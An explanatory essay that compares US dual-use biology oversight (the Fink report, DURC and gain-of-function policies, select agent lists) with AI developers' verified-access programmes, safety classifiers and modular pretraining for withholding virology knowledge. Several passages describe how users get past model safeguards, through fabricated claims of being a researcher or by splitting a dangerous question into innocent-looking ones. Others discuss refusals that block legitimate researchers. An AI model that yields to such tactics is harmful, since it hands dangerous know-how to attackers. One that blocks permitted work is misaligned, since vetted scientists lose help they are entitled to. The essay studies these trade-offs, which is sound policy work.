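# What dual-use research governance teaches about AI refusals that depend on who is asking

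## Dual-use research rules and AI refusals

A context-sensitive refusal is an AI system's decision to help or decline based on who is asking and why, as well as on what the request contains. The case for such decisions starts from questions that both legitimate and malicious users might ask. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this because a vaccine prepares the immune system to spot those features, but so might an attacker who wanted a virus that existing immunity would miss. Both would type the same words, so a system could not tell them apart by reading the request more carefully.

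Wybitul places this question in a "grey zone", where harmfulness depends on facts about the person and their purpose that are not in the text. An AI system that has only the text will refuse some researchers and help some people it should have refused. Helping the wrong person is a bigger problem than any single answer suggests, because people can sometimes split a plainly dangerous question, which the system would refuse, into a series of ordinary ones.

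Biologists and the governments that fund them have worked on the same problem for more than two decades. They have reviewed projects, restricted certain subjects, checked people and institutions, withheld details from papers and screened customers. AI developers are now building controls that resemble several of these.

### Dual-use research, DURC and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. A 2004 US government charter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (2006), similarly defines it as biological research "with legitimate scientific purpose" that someone might misuse to threaten public health or national security. Read literally, this definition covers most infectious disease research. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, the microbiologists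 Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) point out that a car can carry a bomb and a kitchen knife can kill, so the possibility of misuse alone is a poor guide to which work needs attention.

Policymakers therefore singled out a smaller category, dual-use research of concern, or DURC. The US government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) defined it as research that could reasonably be expected to produce results that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security on a large scale. Funding agencies first looked for projects that involved one of 15 named pathogens and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven kinds of effect, such as making the agent spread more easily. They then judged whether each of those projects met the definition. Imperiale and Casadevall thought the definition reasonably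 precise but found that people still could not agree on what it covered, because every case required a judgement about risks and benefits. They thought this judgement was too difficult for the journal editors and local committees who had to make it.

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, gives an organism a new or enhanced property, which includes much of routine genetics. The policy dispute is about work that could make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do this work to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines against them, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

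The American rules changed again on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced the 2012 policy and its successors of 2014, 2017 and 2024. The new policy bars federal funding for what it terms "dangerous gain-of-function" research, whereas under the 2012 policy agencies were mostly asked to manage the risk. The seven outcomes in its definition are almost the same as the seven effects in the 2012 text, but the list of named agents has been removed. According to CIDRAP, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are broad enough to hamper the response to future outbreaks.

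### Mousepox, anthrax and the Fink report

Two events in 2001 set off the debate. One was a paper by an Australian team that had altered the mousepox virus, hoping to control wild mice by making them infertile. The altered virus was deadlier than the original and killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and some readers feared that someone who wanted to do harm would use the paper as a guide.

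The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* describes how the paper came to be published. The researchers asked colleagues whether to submit it, then sent it to the *Journal of Virology* in July 2000. The reviewers and editors raised no concern about misuse, and the journal published it in February 2001. After the outcry, the editor-in-chief reviewed the decision and stood by it. The report's committee agreed, reasoning that the methods were already widely available and that other scientists needed the warning.

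This makes mousepox an awkward founding case. A reviewer who asked the team about its purpose would have received an honest and reassuring answer, because the worrying part was a somewhat surprising result. The team also worked outside the United States, where American rules did not apply. The committee that later proposed new controls would have allowed the paper to be published.

The other event was an actual attack in the weeks after 11 September 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and news organisations. The letters infected 22 people and killed five, according to *Dual-use decision making*. The investigation eventually led the FBI to a scientist inside the US biodefence programme, which matters a great deal for background checks. By 2002, Congress had passed laws on dangerous materials and the people who handle them. These laws created the modern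 system for select agents, the pathogens and toxins that only registered institutions and cleared individuals may hold.

Laws about possession did not touch the problem that mousepox had raised, which was knowledge. The National Research Council's committee took that up. Its study came out in 2003, carries the date 2004, and usually goes by the name of the Fink report, after the committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee found that no national or international body had the authority to examine a proposed experiment in advance and ask whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits. The National Research Council recommended such a review for seven classes of experiment, those that would:

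- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which species a pathogen infects;
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- turn a biological agent or toxin into a usable weapon.

The review would begin with the researcher, who would mark on the usual safety form whether the project fell into one of the classes. The institution's biosafety committee, one of about 400 that already oversaw genetic engineering, would then weigh the benefits against the dangers. It would settle most cases and refer the difficult ones to a national committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The proposal was modelled on the NIH's 1976 guidelines for gene-splicing, which the agency had relaxed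 over the years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The committee opposed any government regulation of publication and preferred to rely on journals. It also rejected any official category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology, believing that vague restrictions would drive scientists away from biodefence and do more damage than an occasional ill-judged paper. The National Research Council conceded that identifying worrying research would not stop a determined individual, and that American oversight would give little protection unless other countries adopted something similar.

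The government acted most visibly on the recommendation to create an advisory board. In March 2004 the US health department, HHS (2004), announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, or NSABB, to advise every federal department that conducts or supports potentially dual-use life-science research. HHS (2005) named 24 members on 29 June 2005, a day before the first meeting. The board differed somewhat from the one the Fink report proposed but had the same goals, according to CIDRAP's *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research*. It could advise but had no power to stop an experiment or a paper. Its hardest case, in 2011, concerned two papers on H5N1 bird flu.

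The board's official page, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, now lists an assignment to find ways of limiting misuse of AI models in biology, including "Know Your Customer" checks that disturb legitimate users as little as possible. It is unclear how much will come of this, since the page names five voting members out of a possible 25 and lists no meeting since November 2024, and the assignment refers to the 2024 policy that the government has replaced.

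### How an AI model comes to refuse

A refusal can come from several places, including the model itself. Developers use safety training to make a model tend to help with requests that seem acceptable and decline those that seem harmful. A model trained this way responds to context, so a question framed as coursework may get a fuller answer than the same question framed as a threat. But it infers that context entirely from what the user has written.

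A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, may also screen requests and answers and block them or send them to a weaker model. Developers can update a classifier more quickly because they do not have to retrain the main model. However, classifiers have to work fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they monitor, and Wybitul notes that adversaries can exploit this gap. Classifiers, too, have mostly judged the text alone.

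Account-level settings use information from outside the conversation. The developer records that a given user or organisation may receive material that others may not, and the safeguards treat that account differently. Wybitul proposed a version that refuses grey-zone requests by default and unlocks one category of knowledge at a time. An identity check costing under two dollars would unlock moderately sensitive material, and more sensitive material would require something like an official biosafety certificate. The proposal was untested. Developers have since begun to run trusted access programmes, which relax some safeguards for vetted users.

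These mechanisms differ in the kind of context they use. Claimed context is what users say about themselves in the conversation, such as that they are a virologist, which the model cannot check. Verified context is facts that someone has checked elsewhere, such as the user's identity, employer or approved project.

A passport or a university post shows who a person is, but it is only weak evidence of what they intend. Claims can also be useful without verification, and much of the oversight of biological research relies on them. Under the 2026 policy, scientists declare in writing whether their project is dangerous gain-of-function research. Lying is riskier for them than for an anonymous chatbot user, who can lose at most an account. Scientists make the declarations under their own names, and the US government can audit up to a quarter of the negative ones each year and exclude offenders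 from federal life-science funding for up to five years.

### Where a gate can act

Both fields can place a check at several points between an idea and its misuse.

| Gate | The decision | Example in biology | Nearest equivalent in an AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which topics need special care | The list of select agents | The topics that a classifier blocks |
| Project | Whether a piece of work may go ahead | Review of a proposal before funding | Approval of a customer's stated use |
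| Person | Whether to trust an individual | A background check | An identity or credential check |
| Institution | Whether an organisation can answer for its staff | Registration of a laboratory | An organisation's account with shared permissions |
| Publication | How much of a result to release | Withholding details from a paper | The detail in an answer, or release of the model itself |
| Supplier | Whether to serve a customer | Checks by companies that sell DNA | Checks before a developer sells access |

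Michael Imperiale, also one of the NSABB's first members, has argued for acting early. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), he called the publication stage "way too late in the process", and other speakers stressed that nobody can take information back once it is out. This is a good reason to act early, but mousepox shows the drawback. The people who review a project at the start have the most power to prevent harm but know the least about what the work will find. Imperiale proposed combining several imperfect checks, so that one might catch what another missed.

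### How a chatbot differs from a laboratory

Some biological controls apply to physical materials, so an inspector can count vials and ask who has the key. Even for these materials, the National Research Council thought it futile to expect the kind of physical restriction that works for nuclear material, because the equipment and expertise had already spread around the world. A chatbot provides only information, and its developer can close a user's account but cannot recall answers already given. American policy still draws a similar line between information and physical material. The 2026 rules generally don't cover purely computational research, even when it involves designing new biological agents, but they apply once a proposal includes plans to make one.

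The new federal review body also has far more time than a chatbot, which must respond in seconds. Its target is 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one, and it can send a proposal back with questions. A chatbot can ask a follow-up question, but the reply will be another unverified claim.

Enforcement of research rules also depends mostly on public funding. An agency can attach conditions to a grant and withdraw it if a university breaks them, while laboratories that take no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy. AI developers are private firms that write most of their own access rules and enforce them on paying customers. Refusals and cumbersome checks may both lose them business. They also have a commercial reason to get verification right, because the specialists turned away by a blanket refusal are among the people to whom the model's knowledge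 is worth most.

The difference in the number of decisions may matter more than any of these. The Fink committee could plan around some 400 local committees reading proposals one at a time. Wybitul estimated, from data on how people use Anthropic's models, that 0.85% of queries would meet extra friction if every question about pathogens required verification, which is 850,000 in every hundred million. A classifier that wrongly refused 0.5% of all traffic, roughly the rate Wybitul gives for one existing system, would wrongly refuse 500,000 queries over the same volume. No committee could read that many, so a developer that wants human judgement anywhere in the process has to apply it once, to the account, and let software handle the requests that follow.

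## How AI developers use context about the requester

Most people can use a chatbot without proving anything about themselves, so the model has only their word for who they are. Developers can get better evidence from the business that runs a service, an identity check, vetting an organisation, or approving a particular project. Each step generally takes more effort than the one before, and fewer people can complete it.

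### Claims in the conversation

A safety-trained model responds to what users write about themselves, so a false claim can work as well as a true one. Wybitul cites published attacks that use made-up context in the conversation, and others that make a model less sensitive to context.

How much a claim should count depends on how much more often honest users make it than dishonest ones. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model the same sensitive question and ten of them mean harm. If 40% of each group mention that they are researchers, the claim carries no information, because one in a thousand of the people who make it means harm, the same rate as among everyone who asked.

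If the model starts giving fuller answers to self-described researchers, all ten attackers will call themselves researchers, while honest users have little reason to change what they type. The claim then comes from 3,996 honest users and ten attackers, or about one attacker in 400 people, so rewarding it has made it a weak sign of danger.

If the credential is instead hard to get, so that half the honest users have one but only one attacker does, the holders are 4,995 honest people and one attacker, or about one attacker in 5,000. Requiring it disadvantages the other 4,995 honest users, who have no credential. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a check is useful only if honest people can pass it much more easily than dishonest people can.

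A model can reasonably act on an unverified claim when little harm would result if the claim were false. Claims of bad intent also deserve more weight than claims of good intent, because few people would pretend to be planning a crime when doing so makes a refusal more likely.

### From a business customer to an approved project

A business that builds a product on an AI model usually writes standing instructions, which the model receives before anything the user types. A software company might explain there that its tool serves hospital pharmacists, which makes a question about dangerous doses look routine. The model cannot check this description, but the business is a paying customer that the AI developer can usually trace and cut off, so it has something to lose by lying. But the description covers the whole service, so someone who borrows a pharmacist's login gets the same treatment as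 the pharmacist.

An identity check gives the developer evidence from outside the conversation. Wybitul values such checks mainly because they create records that investigators can use and may deter some people from misusing the model. When the developer vets an organisation, the user's colleagues and managers might also notice misuse. If the developer also approves the project, it knows what the work is supposed to be and can compare the requests with that.

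People or outside services do this checking in advance, so the safeguards need only look up the account's permissions when a sensitive request arrives.

### Wybitul's framework

Wybitul's 2025 proposal describes how that lookup might work. The developer and subject experts would first sort sensitive knowledge into content categories, each with a field and a risk level, and then choose a verification step for each category. Whenever the model produced an answer, the system would classify it, check whether the user held the right credential, and respond accordingly.

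Experts could start the sorting from existing schemes, such as laboratory biosafety levels and the 2012 DURC policy. Those schemes mostly name whole organisms or broad kinds of work, so the experts would have to break them into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful purposes. Wybitul cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as evidence that this can be done, since its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because chemicals have definite identities, while the boundaries between pieces of biological know-how are much less clear.

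Wybitul's example for pathogen biology has three levels:

| Risk | Example | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Gene-editing protocols | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

A question about viral surface proteins falls into the strictest level whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or from a student who has no laboratory and therefore no certificate. For the moderate level, Wybitul suggests commercial identity services or ORCID, which gives researchers a permanent identifier. Anyone can register with ORCID, so an identifier is weak evidence unless an institution has confirmed the person's affiliation.

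If the classifier was confident that an answer belonged to a restricted category, the system would refuse and tell the user which verification would unlock it. In a borderline case, the system might let the model write the answer but log the exchange in more detail and review the text before releasing it. Repeated violations could lead to tighter restrictions.

Wybitul distinguishes two uses of the framework. In the first, a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. This leaves no honest user worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal. The second use is to stop people from splitting a dangerous question into innocent-looking ones. This requires the developer to restrict answers that it now gives freely, so honest users lose time and some access.

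The estimate that 0.85% of queries would meet friction applies to this second use. Wybitul took Anthropic's published data on a million anonymised conversations, sorted by topic, and added up the shares of topics whose descriptions contained words related to pathogens, cells, genes and similar subjects. A similar search for any biology topic gave 2.98%. Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound because a real system would restrict only some of these conversations.

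The figure is limited because the conversations came from the free and Pro versions of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and so leave out business customers, who may well do more professional biology. It is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show that a working virologist might encounter the check every day even though almost everyone else would never see it.

Wybitul acknowledges other limits. Some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that harmless work also needs, in which case sorting cannot separate the two. Some certificates may be too hard to get or may not exist in a researcher's country, and Wybitul suggests approving these researchers manually in the interim. The system would also link people's real names to their questions, which creates a risk of surveillance and leaks.

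### The biology programmes in December 2026

The programmes that developers have built are coarser than Wybitul's framework. They mostly vet organisations, and they unlock professional biology as a broad area.

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Fable is on general sale, and Mythos is for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists apply for Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that they can now apply for the newer Mythos 5.2 through the same program.

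OpenAI offers several routes to access for biology research. Organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which is both the application form and the contract. GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life-science model, has a separate programme. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model launched in April for qualified business customers in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. A third programme, Rosalind Biodefense, sponsors defensive projects that use the same model. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the programme's terms.

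| Programme | Who may apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life-science professionals; at the launch of Mythos 5.1, only some US organisations had access | Anthropic vets applicants; the launch announcement gives no criteria | Mythos, with safeguards set for professional research and development | Everything covered by the other safeguards |
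| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations doing biology | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | Mainline models for approved biological work | Uses outside the approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide; US university laboratories have their own route | Public benefit, governance and security | The specialised model | Use by anyone the organisation has not approved |
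| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified academic, nonprofit, government-affiliated and company teams worldwide | A defensive application with clear public benefit | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and launch support | Projects without a defensive or public-health purpose |

Payment alone does not give access through any of these routes. OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that buying a subscription or joining a workspace does not automatically give access to the model. Organisations need both an Enterprise or Business agreement and approval, while university laboratories in the United States apply through a separate academic plan with its own checks. Sponsored biodefence teams use the model free of charge through OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*.

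OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives the clearest account of what remains off limits after vetting. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can cause a lot of friction for researchers doing beneficial work, and it describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements. Their users get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the system still blocks material associated with weaponisation or other acute risks, so a verified biologist can still get a refusal.

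Two of OpenAI's three principles for GPT-Rosalind concern the applicant organisation's ability to control access. The organisation must have governance and misuse-prevention controls, and must keep the model in a secure environment for approved users only. The other principle is that the research should be legitimate and have a clear public benefit. OpenAI is mostly checking whether the institution could prevent or notice misuse, and its contract requires the institution to try. These requirements don't show what an individual scientist intends.

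Trusted Access for Biology Research comes closest to approving a project. Customers agree by contract to use it only for the activities in their approved application, such as vaccine development, data analysis or supervised teaching. The terms don't mention automatically checking each prompt against the approved work. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time and can suspend access at its discretion. Still, a researcher who moved from the approved project to a riskier one could go unnoticed for a while, especially if each question looked like ordinary biology.

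### What happens without verification

When a biologist without verification asks Fable about life-science research and development, its safeguards usually redirect the question to Anthropic's Opus models instead of refusing it outright. While Anthropic was still setting up its access programme, *Expanding support for scientists* explained that biology and chemistry researchers would have to stay with Opus for the time being, even under a new plan for verified university laboratories. That plan confirmed that someone led a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution, so Anthropic evidently wanted more than proof of a university post before releasing its strongest biological capabilities. Ordinary health and classroom questions now trigger the switch much less often, because a change described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cut biology-related switches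 by about 85%.

The fallback may not be much worse. On Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%. But Anthropic ran Opus with its safeguards off, so an ordinary user might get worse results. In OpenAI's launch results, the specialised GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the eleven tasks in a benchmark of biological research, so an unapproved scientist would have lost little or nothing by using GPT-5.4 on the other five.

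Verified users give up some privacy. Anthropic by default keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It has begun introducing a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure. Automated monitoring still runs there, but the customer does any human review by default. This eases the surveillance problem that Wybitul raised, since the developer no longer holds the record of who asked what. However, it also means that the user's employer does the first human review of a suspicious exchange.

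Governments also have some control over access. Mythos 5, an earlier version, became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations only after the US government lifted export controls. When Mythos 5.1 was released, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about extending access to partners abroad. At that point, a foreign laboratory with strong credentials could not have used the model, even if Anthropic trusted the laboratory.

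### Access for cyber defenders

Computer security has the same problem, because people can use the same skill to find flaws to fix or flaws to exploit. The developers respond with differential access, which means giving defenders more capable tools than everyone else, or giving them the tools sooner.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is broader than its biology programme. Security teams can apply for reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so a team may get useful access without being approved for Mythos, the most restricted model. Eligible customers whose existing agreements barred Anthropic from storing their data could keep those terms with Mythos 5.2 until the new storage system arrives.

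Anthropic has also loosened its restrictions on users it has not vetted. Fable 5.1 will look for software vulnerabilities for anyone, but it still passes to Opus models any requests to write code that exploits them, do penetration testing (attacking a system to see whether its defences hold) or scan compiled programs. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session in its coding tool after the change. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. They are the same model, so most of the gap probably comes from the remaining safeguards.

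Sorting requesters this way may be easier in security than in biology. A company can often prove that it owns the system it wants to test, but a biologist has no equivalent proof. Security defenders can also use a head start quickly, since a software team may be able to repair a flaw within days. By contrast, OpenAI says that it usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from finding a drug target to regulatory approval in the United States. Vaccines can come much faster. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which has access to GPT-Rosalind, wants to have them ready within 100 days of identifying a threat, though even that would be a long wait during an outbreak.

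Rosalind Biodefense nevertheless applies the same idea to biology. It supports work on early detection, epidemic modelling, non-drug measures, and medical countermeasures. Several of these could help before a vaccine existed, which makes them better suited to a short head start.

### Separating a capability inside a model

Fable and Mythos contain the same knowledge, and only the safeguards keep it from unverified users, so anyone who defeats them gets it. The most secure alternative would be to train a separate model for each group of users and leave the virology texts out of the public one. But a developer with five access levels would have to pay for five training runs.

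Wybitul suggested putting restricted knowledge into separate parts of one model. If a question activated the virology part, for example, an outside mechanism would check the user's credentials and block the answer if they were missing. An attacker who kept that part switched off to avoid the check would also lose the knowledge in it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built and tested a related design, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. The developer switches GRAM's modules on or off according to what knowledge a user or deployment may access.

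Current language models consist of many layers, and each layer contains a processing block known as an MLP. GRAM keeps a large core block in every layer and adds several small modules beside it, one for each restricted field. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the core block, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. To withhold virology from a user, the developer sets the virology module's $m_i$ to 0.

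This works only if most of the model's knowledge of virology is in the virology module, and the training procedure steers it there. When the model trains on virology texts, both the core and the virology module are active. Training always adjusts the module but adjusts the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). When the model trains on general text, training always adjusts the core. In a fifth of those cases, it also switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without one.

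To measure how much of a capability remained, Roland and colleagues compared each model with an ordinary one trained on all the data. They used a compute ratio:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the model under test})}{L^{-1}(\text{loss of the ordinary model})}$$

Loss is the model's error in predicting text from a given field. $L^{-1}$ converts a loss into the amount of training the ordinary model needed to reach it. A ratio of 1 means the tested model predicts that text as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it predicts the text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

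The first experiment used two million computer-generated children's stories on 48 topics, four of which served as restricted fields. GRAM scored 0.95 on average on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On stories about deadlines, a topic it was meant to lose, its score fell to 0.61, compared with 0.65 with filtering. GRAM's score stayed far from zero, presumably because a model trained on thousands of other stories can predict much of a story about a deadline.

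In the second, more realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on web pages, scientific papers and computer code. The four restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. GRAM's performance was close to that of the filtered models, both on the fields it kept and on those it removed, and it used the training compute of one model instead of five. A developer can use the four modules in any combination, so a single training run yields 16 access profiles.

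They then tried to restore the missing capabilities by training the models further on about half a million tokens, or word fragments, from the removed fields. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did. A method that tries to erase knowledge after training did much worse, losing most of its effect. The test simulated a fairly weak attacker, and Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data could partly restore the capabilities even in a model that had never seen the material.

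Another method, which trains a model on general text and then adds a small adapter for each restricted field, did about as well as GRAM in most of these tests with the same amount of training compute. GRAM did better in two situations that a real developer would probably face. The adapters generally performed worse when several ran together, while GRAM's modules combined without loss. GRAM also did better with incomplete labels. When only half the training texts were labelled by field, its ratio on the removed fields was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. Under those two methods, unlabelled virology texts end up in the general training data, whereas GRAM's virology module seems to learn much of their content.

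In the last experiments, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the removed capabilities fell further behind as the models grew, while the retained ones stayed close to normal. This is the most encouraging result for developers, although Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once, and 5 billion parameters is small by commercial standards. They also do not know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

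Overlapping knowledge is a harder problem. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when a restricted capability shares much of its content with a permitted one, and immunology and virology share a great deal. Switching off a module for all of virology would also take away what a medical student needs along with what an attacker wants. Narrower modules might help, and the method still worked with 20 topics in the story experiments. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker who ask the same question about antibodies would need the same module however narrow it was, so the developer would still have to decide which of them to trust.

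## Deciding which subjects are restricted

A developer has to decide which questions require a credential before it can ask anyone for one. Even a perfect identity check does little good if dangerous questions never trigger it. In Wybitul's framework, experts first sort knowledge into categories, while GRAM starts with training texts that someone has labelled by field.

American policymakers have decided which biology research to restrict by naming pathogens, describing worrying results, and asking experts to judge what a project is likely to produce. Most of their rules combine these methods, and over time they have relied less on naming pathogens and more on expert judgement.

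### Lists of named agents

A list of names is the easiest rule to apply, since a laboratory either has an organism or it doesn't. The select agent list is one example. A 2002 law requires the Secretary of Agriculture to list agents and toxins that could pose a severe threat to animals or plants, and to review the list every two years. The health department keeps a parallel list for threats to people.

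APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2024), a rule from the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service, lists the criteria for restricting an agent. Officials consider how the agent causes disease and spreads, how it would affect the sale of farm products, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. Since Congress amended the law in 2018, they must also consider whether listing the agent would hinder research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it.

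Restricting a pathogen can hinder useful research on it. Three species of Brucella, bacteria that infect cattle, bison and sometimes people, were select agents, so scientists who wanted to develop better vaccines for wildlife had to follow the select agent rules. Of the 69 comments that APHIS received on its proposed changes, 44 supported removing all three species from the list, 11 supported removing one of them, and only two opposed removal. APHIS agreed that the rules burdened researchers, and it thought attackers were unlikely to use the bacteria, partly because a vaccine and effective antibiotics already existed.

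The three species came off the list on 16 January 2025, nearly five years after APHIS first asked for comments. In a separate announcement, APHIS (2024) said that removing the barriers would greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics. The change gave scientists easier access to the species, but the recommended laboratory precautions for Brucella stayed the same.

APHIS removed African horse sickness virus at the same time. One commenter objected that the disease kills many of the animals it infects and that no vaccine was available in the United States. APHIS replied that the law is also about how likely someone is to use an agent as a weapon and what would happen if they did. The revision also tightened some controls. Nipah virus moved into Tier 1, the group under the strictest rules, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*.

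### Agents crossed with effects

The US government's 2012 DURC policy crossed its list of agents with a list of effects. The 15 agents were all select agents already, and included the microbes behind anthrax, plague and smallpox. The seven effects that brought a project with one of them under review were:

- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
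- making it hardier or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct agent that was on the list.

The policy therefore covered 105 combinations of agent and effect. A laboratory developing a faster test for anthrax would normally have fallen outside all of them, even though it worked with a listed agent. The policy also made one allowance for purpose by counting work that disrupted immunity only if it had no clinical or agricultural justification.

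The list still covered some very small-scale work. The select agent rules exempt small amounts of certain toxins, but Wright State University, in *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC)*, told researchers to assess projects involving any quantity of botulinum toxin. A minimum quantity makes more sense when the concern is theft of a poison than when it is what people might learn from an experiment.

The best-known gap in the 2012 policy concerned horsepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2018 *PLOS ONE* published work by a team that had built the virus from synthetic DNA. *Horsepox Research Accentuates Urgency for Global Action to Reduce Biological Risks*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, warned that the published methods could make it easier to recreate smallpox. The team had worked in Canada with private money, so American policy did not apply. NTI thought a federally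 funded American laboratory would probably have escaped review too. Horsepox was not on the policy's list of agents, and the policy covered recreating extinct agents only if they were listed.

ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox* reported that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, saw the horsepox experiment as a prime example of the gaps in DURC review. A case study in the Pandora Report (2024) found less cause for alarm, because horsepox is 98% identical to the virus in the original smallpox vaccine, so its risks may be no greater, and because repeating the work would take advanced skill.

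Both views may be partly right. Horsepox may not have belonged on the list, but the experience of making it could still have been useful to someone interested in a worse virus. A list of organisms can't cover that kind of knowledge well, and DNA suppliers have a similar problem when they screen orders against lists of sequences.

### The wider policy of 2024

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) expanded the range of research subject to oversight and divided it into two categories. It never took effect in its original form. According to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, an executive order issued one day before the start date required agencies to revise or replace it. The policy is still useful for comparison because it used both a long list and an open-ended judgement.

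| | 2012 policy | 2024 policy, Category 1 | 2024 policy, Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 15 named agents and toxins | All select agents, all pathogens in the highest risk group and most in the next | Any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious disease, or likely to become one through the work |
| Outcomes | Seven | Nine | Four: spreading better, causing worse disease, evading immunity, or making or using an extinct or already enhanced pandemic pathogen |
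| Final judgement | Whether someone could directly misapply the results, with broad consequences | Whether someone could misapply the results with little or no modification | Whether the work would involve an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen that might pose a significant threat |

Category 1 kept the structure of the 2012 policy but expanded both the agents and the outcomes it covered. It would have covered Brucella even after APHIS removed it from the select agent list, because Brucella also belongs to the second-highest risk group. *DURC/PEPP Category 1 Agent List*, a North Dakota State University guide for researchers, includes all three of the removed species. The new outcomes also left out the allowance for clinical or agricultural work on immunity. A vaccine researcher's purpose could therefore no longer keep a project out of review, though reviewers would have considered it when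 they weighed the benefits.

Category 2 had no fixed list, so it could apply to a pathogen nobody had thought of. It depended on what experts "reasonably anticipated", which the US government defined as an outcome that people with relevant expertise would expect "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident that it would happen, but an outcome that was possible but highly unlikely did not count. The definition gave no number, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a 2% chance was trivial.

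A rule based on expectations also depends on people foreseeing the danger, and reviewers could easily have missed it in the mousepox case. The 2024 policy partly dealt with this by requiring scientists to stop and report if their work turned out to fall within either category.

Even so, the wider policy might not have covered horsepox. Recreating an extinct agent was no longer a Category 1 outcome, and Category 2 included it only for pathogens likely to cause a pandemic in people.

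The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) called the policy a major step forward, but many of the people who would have had to apply it were less happy. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but struggled to tell what it covered. One pointed out that people at their university change the host range of ordinary laboratory organisms "all the time", and worried about having to review every *E. coli* on campus.

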